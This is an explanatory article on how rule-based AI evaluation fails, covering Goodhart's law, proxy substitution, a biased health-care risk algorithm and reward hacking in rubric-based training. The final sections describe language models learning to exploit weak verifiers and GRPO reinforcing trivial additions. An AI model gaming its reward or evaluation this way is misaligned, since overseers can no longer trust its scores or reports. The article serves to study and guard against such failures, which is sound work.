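# How rule-based evaluation of AI systems fails: proxy substitution, scope creep and ambiguity

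## What is rule-based evaluation of AI, and how can it fail?

Rule-based evaluation of an AI system means judging it against criteria written in advance, using a fixed procedure. Code, a language model or a person with a form can carry out the procedure. AI companies use this method to compare models or decide whether to release one, and regulators, employers and hospitals use it to check whether a system is fair or safe enough to use. The method fails in some recurring ways. People start to treat the measured number as the goal, apply the evaluation to things nobody designed it for, and disagree about what the same criterion requires.

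### The main forms

The most familiar form is the benchmark, a dataset paired with a scoring metric (the definition adopted in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026). A model might answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions while a script compares each answer with a key. A script like this can't grade longer answers, so evaluators often write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for grading a single response, and have a second language model, called a model judge, apply it. A rubric for a medical question might give two points if the reply names a dangerous drug interaction and one if it suggests calling a pharmacist.

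In a statutory bias audit, the law specifies what the auditor calculates. New York City requires such audits for certain hiring tools, and they centre on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. A compliance checklist is a set of yes-or-no items, such as whether the vendor keeps conversation logs for six months. A capability threshold is a level of ability, usually a dangerous one, that a developer names before testing, together with what the developer will do if a model reaches it. For example, a developer might commit that if a model gives a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon, it will withhold the model until stronger safeguards are ready.

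### Four layers of an evaluation

A hypothetical hospital is deciding whether to let a chatbot answer questions from patients who have just gone home after surgery. The hospital wants to establish that the chatbot's advice is safe, so safety is the *intended property*. Nobody can observe safety directly, so a committee writes a checklist of twenty items. One item, or *criterion*, requires the chatbot to send patients with warning signs to urgent care. To check this, a technician sends the chatbot 100 made-up messages from patients with warning signs, and a script searches each reply for phrases such as "emergency department". This is the *measurement procedure*. The share of replies with a matching phrase is the proxy, the measurable quantity that takes the place of the intended property. The chatbot passes if at least 95 of the 100 replies match, which is the *decision threshold*.

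Any of these layers can be wrong while the others are sound. The checklist may have no item about medicine doses, which leaves the criteria incomplete however well the technician tests them. The script may count "you do not need to go to the emergency department" as a success. A pass mark of 95 allows five missed emergencies in every hundred. Improving the script cannot settle whether that is tolerable, because it depends on how many seriously ill patients will write in and who else is watching over them.

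Social scientists have long drawn similar distinctions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science with four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. Their example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator picks the groups, defines demeaning text through linguistic patterns such as comparing people to animals, and trains annotators to count the patterns. A colleague who objects that the patterns leave out common slurs is disputing the definition, and better annotators would not help. Wallach and colleagues want to separate disputes about definitions from disputes about measurement, partly so that people without technical training can join the argument about definitions. Their framework ends with the measurements, so an institution that has to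 approve or reject something also needs a threshold.

### Why institutions write rules down

An experienced nurse who talked with the chatbot for a week would probably learn more about it than the hospital would from running the script. But the nurse would cost far more, and the hospital would have to pay again after every software update. For large comparisons, the difference in cost is decisive. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks with up to 1,000 items each, or almost three million answers at most, and left out any benchmark that needed human graders.

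Written rules also make evaluation more consistent. If three vendors bid for the hospital's contract, all three face the same messages and the same pass mark, and the result does not depend on who reviews them. People outside the committee can also check a written rule. A rejected vendor can ask which messages its chatbot failed and dispute the scoring, and after an accident a patient's family can find out what the hospital tested and what it left out. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) lists contesting claims and testing compliance with regulations among the uses of an AI audit, and holds that a strong audit is open about its scope, its thresholds and the limits of its data. A committee that relies on unwritten judgement has no threshold to disclose. The drawback of openness is that a vendor who knows the pass mark can build its chatbot to meet it.

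### Construct validity

Whether the hospital should trust its checklist depends on the checklist's construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, fairness or, here, safe advice. The idea comes from psychologists, who needed a way to assess tests of attributes they could not verify directly, such as personality (Bean et al., 2025, *Measuring what Matters*). Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalized it in 1955.

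No single statistic can show that a test is valid, so researchers gather several kinds of evidence. They ask whether the test covers the whole construct (content validity), whether its scores agree with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and whether they differ from measures of different things (discriminant validity). They also ask whether scores predict later outcomes, such as whether chatbots that score well on the hospital's test go on to harm fewer patients. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two common faults. Construct underrepresentation means that the test covers only part of the property, as when the hospital tests chatbots on emergencies but not on medicines. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the property affects the score, such as a fluent or wordy style.

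A repeatable score does not fix either fault. The script may return 97 every time the technician runs it, but a benchmark can give the same score every time while consistently missing part of its target. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, makes this point about reliability in general.

Medicine has an example of a metric that measured the wrong thing. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer of which entries in a patient's medical record best predict a stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injury and colonoscopy, made no medical sense. The data recorded a stroke only if the patient had seen a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care.

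AI benchmarks have a similar problem. Desai and colleagues checked, for each pair of benchmarks, whether the 53 models ranked in a similar order on both. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. This does not prove that any of them is invalid, because their designers may have had good reasons to define safety differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as tests of the same ability. Models' accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, tracked their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks, which is harder to explain by differing definitions. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias figure in recent commercial model releases, so developers who publish it may be reporting reasoning ability as fairness.

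### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

A test can have good construct validity when it is finished and lose it later because people have begun to rely on the result. This is usually called Goodhart's law, and the name comes from British monetary policy. After the economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. His results, published in 1970, suggested that it was, because the amount of money people held had a fairly stable relationship with incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on lending, since officials could control the amount of money through interest rates alone if the relationship held.

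The limits ended in 1971, and the relationship for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, broke down almost at once. Goodhart's memoir *Whither Now?* attributes much of this to the reform itself. Banks could now compete for deposits, and they bid interest rates up until some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and redepositing it. Broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Narrow money, which was not the Bank's main gauge, stayed on its old path. Goodhart also noticed that in other developed countries between 1972 and 1974, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator.

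Goodhart turned this observation into a joking footnote to a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies that paper as the law's first appearance. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original version, which is that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. Goodhart dropped the hedge "tend to" when he restated the law in the memoir. The banks were competing for business, as the reform encouraged them to do, and the regularity failed without anyone having to cheat.

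Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, arrived at a parallel law, arguably before Goodhart did. Campbell's law says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process they use it to monitor. The second effect goes beyond Goodhart's law because it involves damage to the work as well as to the number. One of Campbell's examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to schoolchildren's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, they argued that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test.

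The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on audit in British universities. She was taking up a similar line by Keith Hoskin. She complained that audit changes the institutions it monitors. In *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000) she added that audit appears to test how well academics perform, while everyone involved knows that it tests how amenable they are to audit.

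Strathern's sentence is catchier than Goodhart's but much looser, because it doesn't specify what sort of measure or pressure it covers. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect more precisely, as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, ranging from noise in the measure to deliberate manipulation.

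### Four failures at one hospital

*Proxy substitution* happens when evaluators, or the people they evaluate, treat the proxy as the goal. The hospital's vendor scores 91 on the first attempt, works out what the script searches for, and adds a line to every reply telling patients to go to the emergency department if they are worried. The score rises to 100, but the chatbot is no better at telling a bruise from a blood clot, and patients who see the same warning under every answer soon stop reading it. The committee makes the same substitution when it starts reporting "safety: 100%" to the hospital's board. Even a proxy as crude as this script does limited harm as long as everyone treats it as a rough clue.

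Real hospitals have done much the same. When England set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances or cancelled operations to move staff to the emergency room, according to research that Thomas and Uminsky review. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but in a survey 69% of patients reported being seen that quickly.

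*Scope creep* is an unplanned change in what an evaluation covers, whom it covers or what people take its result to show. Suppose the chatbot passes without the vendor gaming the script. The committee tested it on messages from adults recovering from surgery, but six months later the children's ward is using it, the vendor has replaced the underlying model, and the hospital cites the approval on its website as proof that the chatbot is "clinically safe". The score is still accurate for the original model and those adult patients, but it doesn't show how the new model performs with children. This is why Wallach and colleagues insist that evaluators re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

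*Ambiguity growth* is an increase in the number of defensible readings of a criterion as it is applied to new cases. Another item on the checklist requires the chatbot to refer patients to a clinician "when appropriate". In the first round of testing, the messages described either chest pain or mild soreness, and the two nurses who graded the replies agreed on all of them. The nurses then graded replies to real messages. One patient wanted to stop taking a painkiller, and another had already phoned the ward twice and been told not to worry. One nurse thought a referral was appropriate in both cases, and the other thought it was appropriate in neither. The wording of the criterion had not changed, but it supported both readings.

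*Criteria drift* is a change in evaluators' criteria that comes from seeing the outputs they are grading. Suppose a nurse is grading chatbots' replies to patients. On Monday she passes replies that end with "this may or may not be serious". By Thursday, after reading three hundred of them, she has decided that such replies are useless to a frightened patient, and she fails them. Her new standard may well be better, and perhaps she could only have found it by reading the replies. But a chatbot graded on Monday was held to a different standard from one graded on Thursday, and nobody can tell this from the scores.

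The hospital would need a different check for each problem. Comparing the chatbot's score with a doctor's review of what happened to actual patients could expose proxy substitution. To catch scope creep, someone has to compare the approval document with a list of the wards and software versions now in use. Having two nurses grade the same replies independently will reveal ambiguity, and having one nurse regrade her own early work without seeing her first marks will reveal drift. Fixing one problem can also cause another. If the committee gets tired of arguing about "when appropriate" and rewrites the item to require the words "contact your doctor", the nurses will agree again, but the vendor will know it can pass the item by adding those words.

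## Why does a measure stop tracking the property it stands for?

In all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms, someone has a goal, G, that they can't observe, so they rely on a measure, M, and accept only the options whose M reaches some threshold. For example, an AI company might train a hundred versions of a model and keep those that score at least 80 on a benchmark. This selection alone can cause *regressional* and *extremal* Goodhart effects. *Causal* effects arise when the company changes the system instead of just choosing among versions, and *adversarial* effects require a second party with goals of its own.

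### Regressional Goodhart

In the simplest case, the measure M equals the property G plus normally distributed random noise. A version with a high score is probably good, but noise probably also raised its score, so a company that selects for high scores selects for both quality and favorable noise.

Suppose that quality varies across versions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that the error does the same, and that both are normal and independent of each other. One version scores 3. G and the error have identical distributions and add up to 3, so on average each contributes half, and the expected quality of that version is 1.5. More generally, when both means are zero, the expected quality is the score multiplied by G's share of the total variance:

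E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

With the original test, a version that scores 3 has a less than 2% chance of having a true quality of 3 or more. If the company retests that version on fresh questions, it should expect a score of about 1.5, and the drop would not mean that the version had got worse. A longer test that cut the error variance to a quarter would raise the expected quality of a version scoring 3 from 1.5 to 2.4.

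If the company tests a hundred such versions and picks the top scorer, the winner's score will average about 3.5 and its quality about 1.8. If the company could observe quality directly, it would pick a version with a quality of about 2.5. The benchmark still helps a lot, because a version picked at random would average 0. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the gap between the winner's score and its quality unavoidable, since no measure is exact, but its size depends on the test. A model that would get 80% of all possible questions right will usually score between 72% and 88% on 100 randomly chosen questions.

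### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal effects occur when selection pushes the measure M into a range where it no longer relates to the property G as it did before. This can happen because M only ever approximated G, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. They write such a measure as M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′(s) is an error that depends on the system's state s.

For example, a company might notice that human raters prefer longer answers and use length as a rough score for quality. Suppose that true quality is L − 0.05L², where L is the length in hundreds of words. Between 50 and 300 words, this is close to a straight line, so anyone who only had answers of that length would reasonably conclude that each extra hundred words adds almost a point. But the squared term grows from less than half a point at 300 words to 20 points at 2,000, so quality peaks at 1,000 words and falls to zero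 at 2,000, the same as for an empty answer.

The other cause is a change of regime, where the relationship differs on either side of some boundary a: G = M + x when M is at most a, and G = M + y when M is above it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. A benchmark with mistakes in its answer key has a similar boundary. If the key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, a model that always answers correctly scores 95. Up to that point, a higher score usually means more knowledge, but a model can score above 95 only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes, either by luck or because it has seen the key.

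More data would fix the length problem if it included some long answers, but no amount would reveal the faulty key if all the models scored between 60 and 90.

### Causal Goodhart

Manheim and Garrabrant use windmills to illustrate causal Goodhart, in which pursuing a goal changes the relationship between the measure and that goal. A company that wants wind power might map where the wind blows hardest and fill the best valley with windmills. The windmills slow the wind, so even a perfect map stops being accurate. Unlike the regressional and extremal effects, causal Goodhart requires neither noise nor a mistake about the original conditions.

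They describe three versions. In the first, G and M have a *shared cause*. Accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark and usefulness to customers might both depend on how well a model follows instructions, so the benchmark predicts usefulness as long as models differ in that skill. Suppose a developer then trains every version to follow instructions almost perfectly. The models become more useful, but the remaining differences in accuracy are unrelated to the remaining differences in usefulness, so the benchmark no longer helps the developer choose between versions. Further selection on it could even be counterproductive.

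An *intermediary* is a link in the chain from G to M, such as the emergency warnings in the hospital chatbot's replies. Once the vendor had added a warning to every reply, the score no longer depended on whether the chatbot recognised an emergency. *Metric manipulation* means setting M directly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades. Similarly, a developer could claim that the questions its model gets wrong are confusing and delete them. Developers can do all of these in good faith. For example, a warning on every reply may look like a sensible precaution.

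### Adversarial Goodhart

In the adversarial case, one party chooses the measure and another party, with different aims, responds to it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the first party, called the regulator, uses the measure M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is error. The second party, the agent, knows this and selects its own options by M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is the agent's goal.

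Someone can exploit the error in another person's measure by favouring options where their own goal multiplied by that error is high. Suppose a hospital scores chatbots on how safe their advice is, and a vendor wants a chatbot that is cheap to run. The vendor builds many versions and favours those where cheapness multiplied by the error in the hospital's score is high. If the error is as often negative as positive, this product has no correlation with cheapness across all the versions. But the hospital accepts only high scorers, whose errors are mostly positive, and among those a high product is correlated with cheapness, so the hospital's selection serves the vendor's aim.

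When the regulator rewards the measure, the agent wants to raise it, in addition to pursuing its earlier goals. The agent looks for another cause of the measure, one the regulator ignored because it had never varied. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. For example, when researchers first validate a benchmark, no model has seen its questions, so prior exposure has no effect on the scores. A developer whose sales depend on its ranking has a reason to expose its model to the questions. Training a model on rubric grades can produce similar effects without anyone intending them.

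Competition can pull a measure away from the property it stands for even if nobody sets out to game it. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) simulates agents that compete on a proxy, with slightly altered copies of the winners replacing some of the losers. Practices that favour the proxy become more common because the agents that use them survive. The effect on the goal depends on the angle between the proxy and the goal. At 60 degrees, work aimed purely at the proxy still gives the goal half the benefit, at 90 degrees it gives none, and beyond that it does damage. The drift eventually settles at a level that depends on how much information the proxy carries and how strongly the agents want to do their jobs well. AI developers who copy the training methods of whichever model tops a leaderboard could be in a similar position, though Braganza's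 simulation is far too simple to predict how far they would drift.

### When selection helps, stalls or does harm

In the regressional example, a higher score always meant higher expected quality, but that depends on the shape of the error's distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze other shapes. They keep M = G + error, assume in most of their results that the error is independent of the goal, and accept an ever smaller fraction of top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption.

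The important feature of the error is its tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Under a normal distribution, an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. Under a power law, the probability of an error larger than x shrinks only in proportion to some power of x, so enormous errors occasionally occur.

| Goal | Error | Are they independent? | As selection gets stricter |
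|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Yes | Expected quality keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Yes | Expected quality levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Yes | Expected quality rises, then falls back to the unselected average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Yes | Measure and goal become almost perfectly correlated among top scorers |
| Normal | Normal, with less variance than the goal | Not necessarily | Expected quality keeps rising |
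| Exponential | Power law, larger for worse systems | No | Expected quality falls to its minimum |

Majka and El-Mhamdi call the all-normal case benign. The correlation between measure and goal weakens among the top scorers, but average quality keeps rising with the score. In the earlier example, the correlation is 0.71 across all versions, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.22 among the top 0.01%, while average quality rises from 1.9 in the top 1% to 2.8 in the top 0.01%. An evaluator who looked only at the top scorers would see a weak relationship between score and quality, and might discard a benchmark that was still useful for picking better models.

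When quality has an upper limit, stricter selection can stop improving it. Suppose that quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and that the error in the score is exponential with an average of 0.1. Choosing the top 10% gives an average quality of 0.90, and so does choosing the top 1% or the top 0.001%. Selecting more strictly than the top 10% therefore only favors larger errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect because further selection is useless but does no harm.

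When the error follows a power law, raising the threshold eventually makes passing less informative about quality. In one example, the chance of an error larger than x falls as x to the power −2.5. A perfect system is then 5.7 times as likely as a worthless one to score above 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to score above 10. At very high thresholds, passing indicates almost nothing about quality, because practically every system that passes does so because of an extremely large error. Over some range of thresholds, the correlation between score and quality even turns negative among the systems that pass. A worthless system needs a larger error than a perfect one to pass, and power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a wide margin, so the worst of the accepted systems tend to have the highest scores.

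El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be from this. If the measure and the goal have correlation ρ, choosing a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Hardly any real test could meet that standard, but the rule comes from a case where the goal is bounded and the error is heavy-tailed. When they gave the goal a power-law distribution too, with the same amount of noise but a thicker tail on the error, selection began to backfire only at around the top one in four million. When the goal has the thicker tail, extreme scores nearly always come from extreme quality, so it is right to be very selective.

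When the error is independent of the goal, selecting on the measure never does worse than choosing at random. A better system has at least as good a chance of passing any threshold, because it needs less error in its favor. Selection can lose its earlier gains, but the accepted systems can be worse than average only if the error depends on the goal.

Dependence between the goal and the error isn't enough on its own to cause that. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, expected quality still rises in proportion to the threshold. Their condition guarantees that the measure and the goal are positively correlated, and in the jointly normal case a positively correlated measure never becomes harmful.

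In their harmful example, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger for worse systems. Quality follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and expected quality falls toward 0 as the threshold rises. Surprisingly, given the earlier results, it falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, because only a very bad system is then likely to produce an error large enough to pass the threshold. Doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter with a tail exponent of 3, and to a sixteenth with an exponent of 5.

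El-Mhamdi and Hoang also describe a worst case in which expected quality falls without limit. The measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thicker for worse systems. Confirming that a test is unbiased and has the same error variance for good and bad systems therefore does not rule out harm.

The two papers define a strong Goodhart effect differently, so they disagree about how to classify some cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define it as a negative correlation between the measure and the goal among top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi define it as the expected goal falling to its minimum, so they call the effect weak when the goal is bounded and the error is independent and follows a power law.

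It is unclear which case real AI evaluations resemble. Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring the tails in real applications as future work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that capping a benchmark score at 100 doesn't rule out the worst results, though they call the argument speculative. The error is the measure minus the goal, so if the measure is capped, a huge error means the goal's value is hugely negative. For example, a chatbot could do damage without any limit comparable to the 100-point cap on its safety test score.

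El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate an evaluation that goes wrong in this way. A recommendation algorithm offers a user one item after another for 100 rounds, and the user's tastes gradually shift towards whatever they have already seen. The test used to choose the algorithm gets the user's original tastes right but underestimates how much they will shift. Across 100,000 sampled versions of the algorithm, the correlation between test score and real performance was 0.8, high enough to satisfy most evaluators. Yet the version with the top test score achieved a real performance of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates the danger of testing on a fixed dataset when the system will change the people who use it.

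### Evaluators who mistake the measure for the goal

None of these models includes the people who read the scores. Those people can also lose sight of the goal, even when nobody is gaming the measure and selection is mild.

In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials in bureaucracies come to treat following a rule as the purpose of their job, which he called the displacement of goals. This happens because an organisation needs its officials to follow rules reliably, so it trains and rewards them for doing so. In one of Merton's examples, officials refused citizenship to Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot, because his trip to Antarctica with Richard Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence in the United States.

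Merton's explanation was about institutions, but in 2002 Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed one that applies to anyone making a hard judgement. In what they called attribute substitution, a person answers an easier question in place of a difficult one, often without noticing. For example, someone asked whether a chatbot is safe may check whether it scored above 95 and feel that they have answered the original question.

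Accounting researchers have tested whether managers do this with company targets. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, use the term surrogation for when managers act as though a measure were the strategic aim it represents. For example, a manager might start to believe that the customer survey score is customer satisfaction. The researchers predicted from Kahneman and Frederick's theory that pay would affect surrogation. They ran two experiments comparing managers paid on one measure of a strategic aim with managers paid on several measures of the same aim. Surrogation was more common with a single measure, which is one argument for using several.

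*Surrogation*, a later study, found however that the mere presence of a measure, even without pay attached, was enough to make managers surrogate, and linked this to saving mental effort. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that greater brain activity and longer response times went with less surrogation, which is consistent with that link. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that making people think longer would reduce surrogation.

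Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers who helped choose a strategy were less likely to confuse it with its measures. Deliberating about the strategy without helping to choose it made no difference.

These experiments were about business strategy, and people who evaluate AI may behave differently. But the conditions that encouraged surrogation are common in AI evaluation. Executives often see a single headline number from a benchmark they had no part in choosing, and a release date or a bonus may depend on it.

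### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-documented case of substitution in a deployed algorithm comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that health systems use to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The industry estimates that such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

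The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score. At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The score was meant to reflect the need for care, but the tool predicted how much the patient would cost the following year. Predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since sicker people cost more on average and insurers record every payment.

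The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The tool did not use race as an input, but Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs each year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably partly because of poorer access to care, mistrust of doctors and discrimination. In the notation used earlier, the measure was the goal plus an error that depended on the patient's race.

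Checking the accuracy of the tool's cost predictions by race would not have revealed this, because Black and White patients with similar risk scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

The industry checked such tools against cost. Hileman and Steele (2016), in *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, compared more than 40 models for the Society of Actuaries, and Obermeyer and colleagues report that the tool they studied was among them. Hileman and Steele warned against relying on a single statistic and used several, including breakdowns by illness, age, sex and region. But each statistic compared predicted spending with actual spending. That was appropriate for one major use of these models, moving money between insurers so that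 those with expensive customers don't lose out, because cost is what matters there. Cost became a proxy for need when hospitals used the scores to decide who needed help.

Doctors did little to correct the problem, even though they saw additional information about each patient before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same risk scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

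The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients who automatically qualify from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. People often misreport how they got the number. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested that separately, by training new models that differed only in what they predicted. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. That change is large, but much smaller than in the simulation, which used information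 no tool would have in advance about how ill patients turned out to be.

Predicting illness instead of cost reduced overall accuracy only slightly. Patients flagged by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for those flagged by the illness model, who accounted for a larger share of chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758.

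## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a written rubric?

When a developer trains a language model on rubric grades, each round of training changes the model in whatever direction raises the grades. This differs from the cost-based tool, whose scores helped hospitals choose among patients but did not change the patients themselves.

### How rubric-based training works

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that received the highest rewards. For mathematics and code, a program can calculate the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. For open-ended tasks such as medical advice, developers have begun to reward models for meeting the criteria in a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists versions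 of this method for text, images, audio and AI agents.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical procedure. For each question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers turn these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall is a mistake to avoid, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding it. The model in training then writes 16 answers to the question without seeing the rubric. A model judge, known in this role as the verifier, decides whether each answer meets each criterion, and the reward R is the weighted share of criteria met:

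R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier considers the criterion met and 0 if not. If a rubric has one essential, one important and one optional criterion, an answer that meets only the essential and optional ones earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average of the 16 rewards from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely. Suppose that fifteen answers score 0.5 and the sixteenth scores 0.6 because it adds a line about seeing a doctor. The sixteenth is almost four standard deviations above average, and a score of 0.9 would give exactly the same result. GRPO can therefore strongly reinforce a trivial addition when the other answers all score the same.

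The same arithmetic applies to an answer that gets its reward by exploiting a mistake in the verifier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce the trick only if the model happens to produce it and the verifier accepts it. On a hard question, such an answer may be the only one in its group to get any reward, so training pushes the model strongly towards it.

Gunjal and colleagues reported that their best version improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to training on a verifier's overall mark out of ten. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. However, they graded the answers with GPT-4o-mini, the small OpenAI model that had also supplied the training rewards, so a model that had only learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would also have done well. A gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a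 multiple-choice science test, is harder to explain that way.

### Testing the verifier against a stronger panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate real improvement from reward hacking, which means raising the score that training optimises while the intended property fails to improve or gets worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other settings the same.

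A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which had no influence on the training, then graded the answers on the same rubrics. The researchers had chosen the two verifiers by comparing candidates with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers. The strong verifier agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its errors usually favored the answer. In science it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

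Their main measure is the *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test prompts, and the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier credited now but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the verifier newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

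Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The strong verifier therefore prevented most but not all of the exploitation.

The 65% rate leaves out criteria that the model was already meeting, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of the model's total score was undeserved. Training with the weak verifier did improve the medical model's answers. The panel's score for them rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 while the verifier's score kept rising. HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, also rose and then fell, from 0.214 at the start to 0.293 at step 200 and 0.277 at step 450. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score at step 450 was 0.316.

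Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs. But the pattern recurred in two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, which also started near 39% on the medical prompts and rose by about 25 percentage points. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the same company, Scale AI, saw a similar split in newer models trained without their proposed remedy. A stronger judge's score for the medical answers peaked at around step 240 and then fell, while the verifier's score kept rising.

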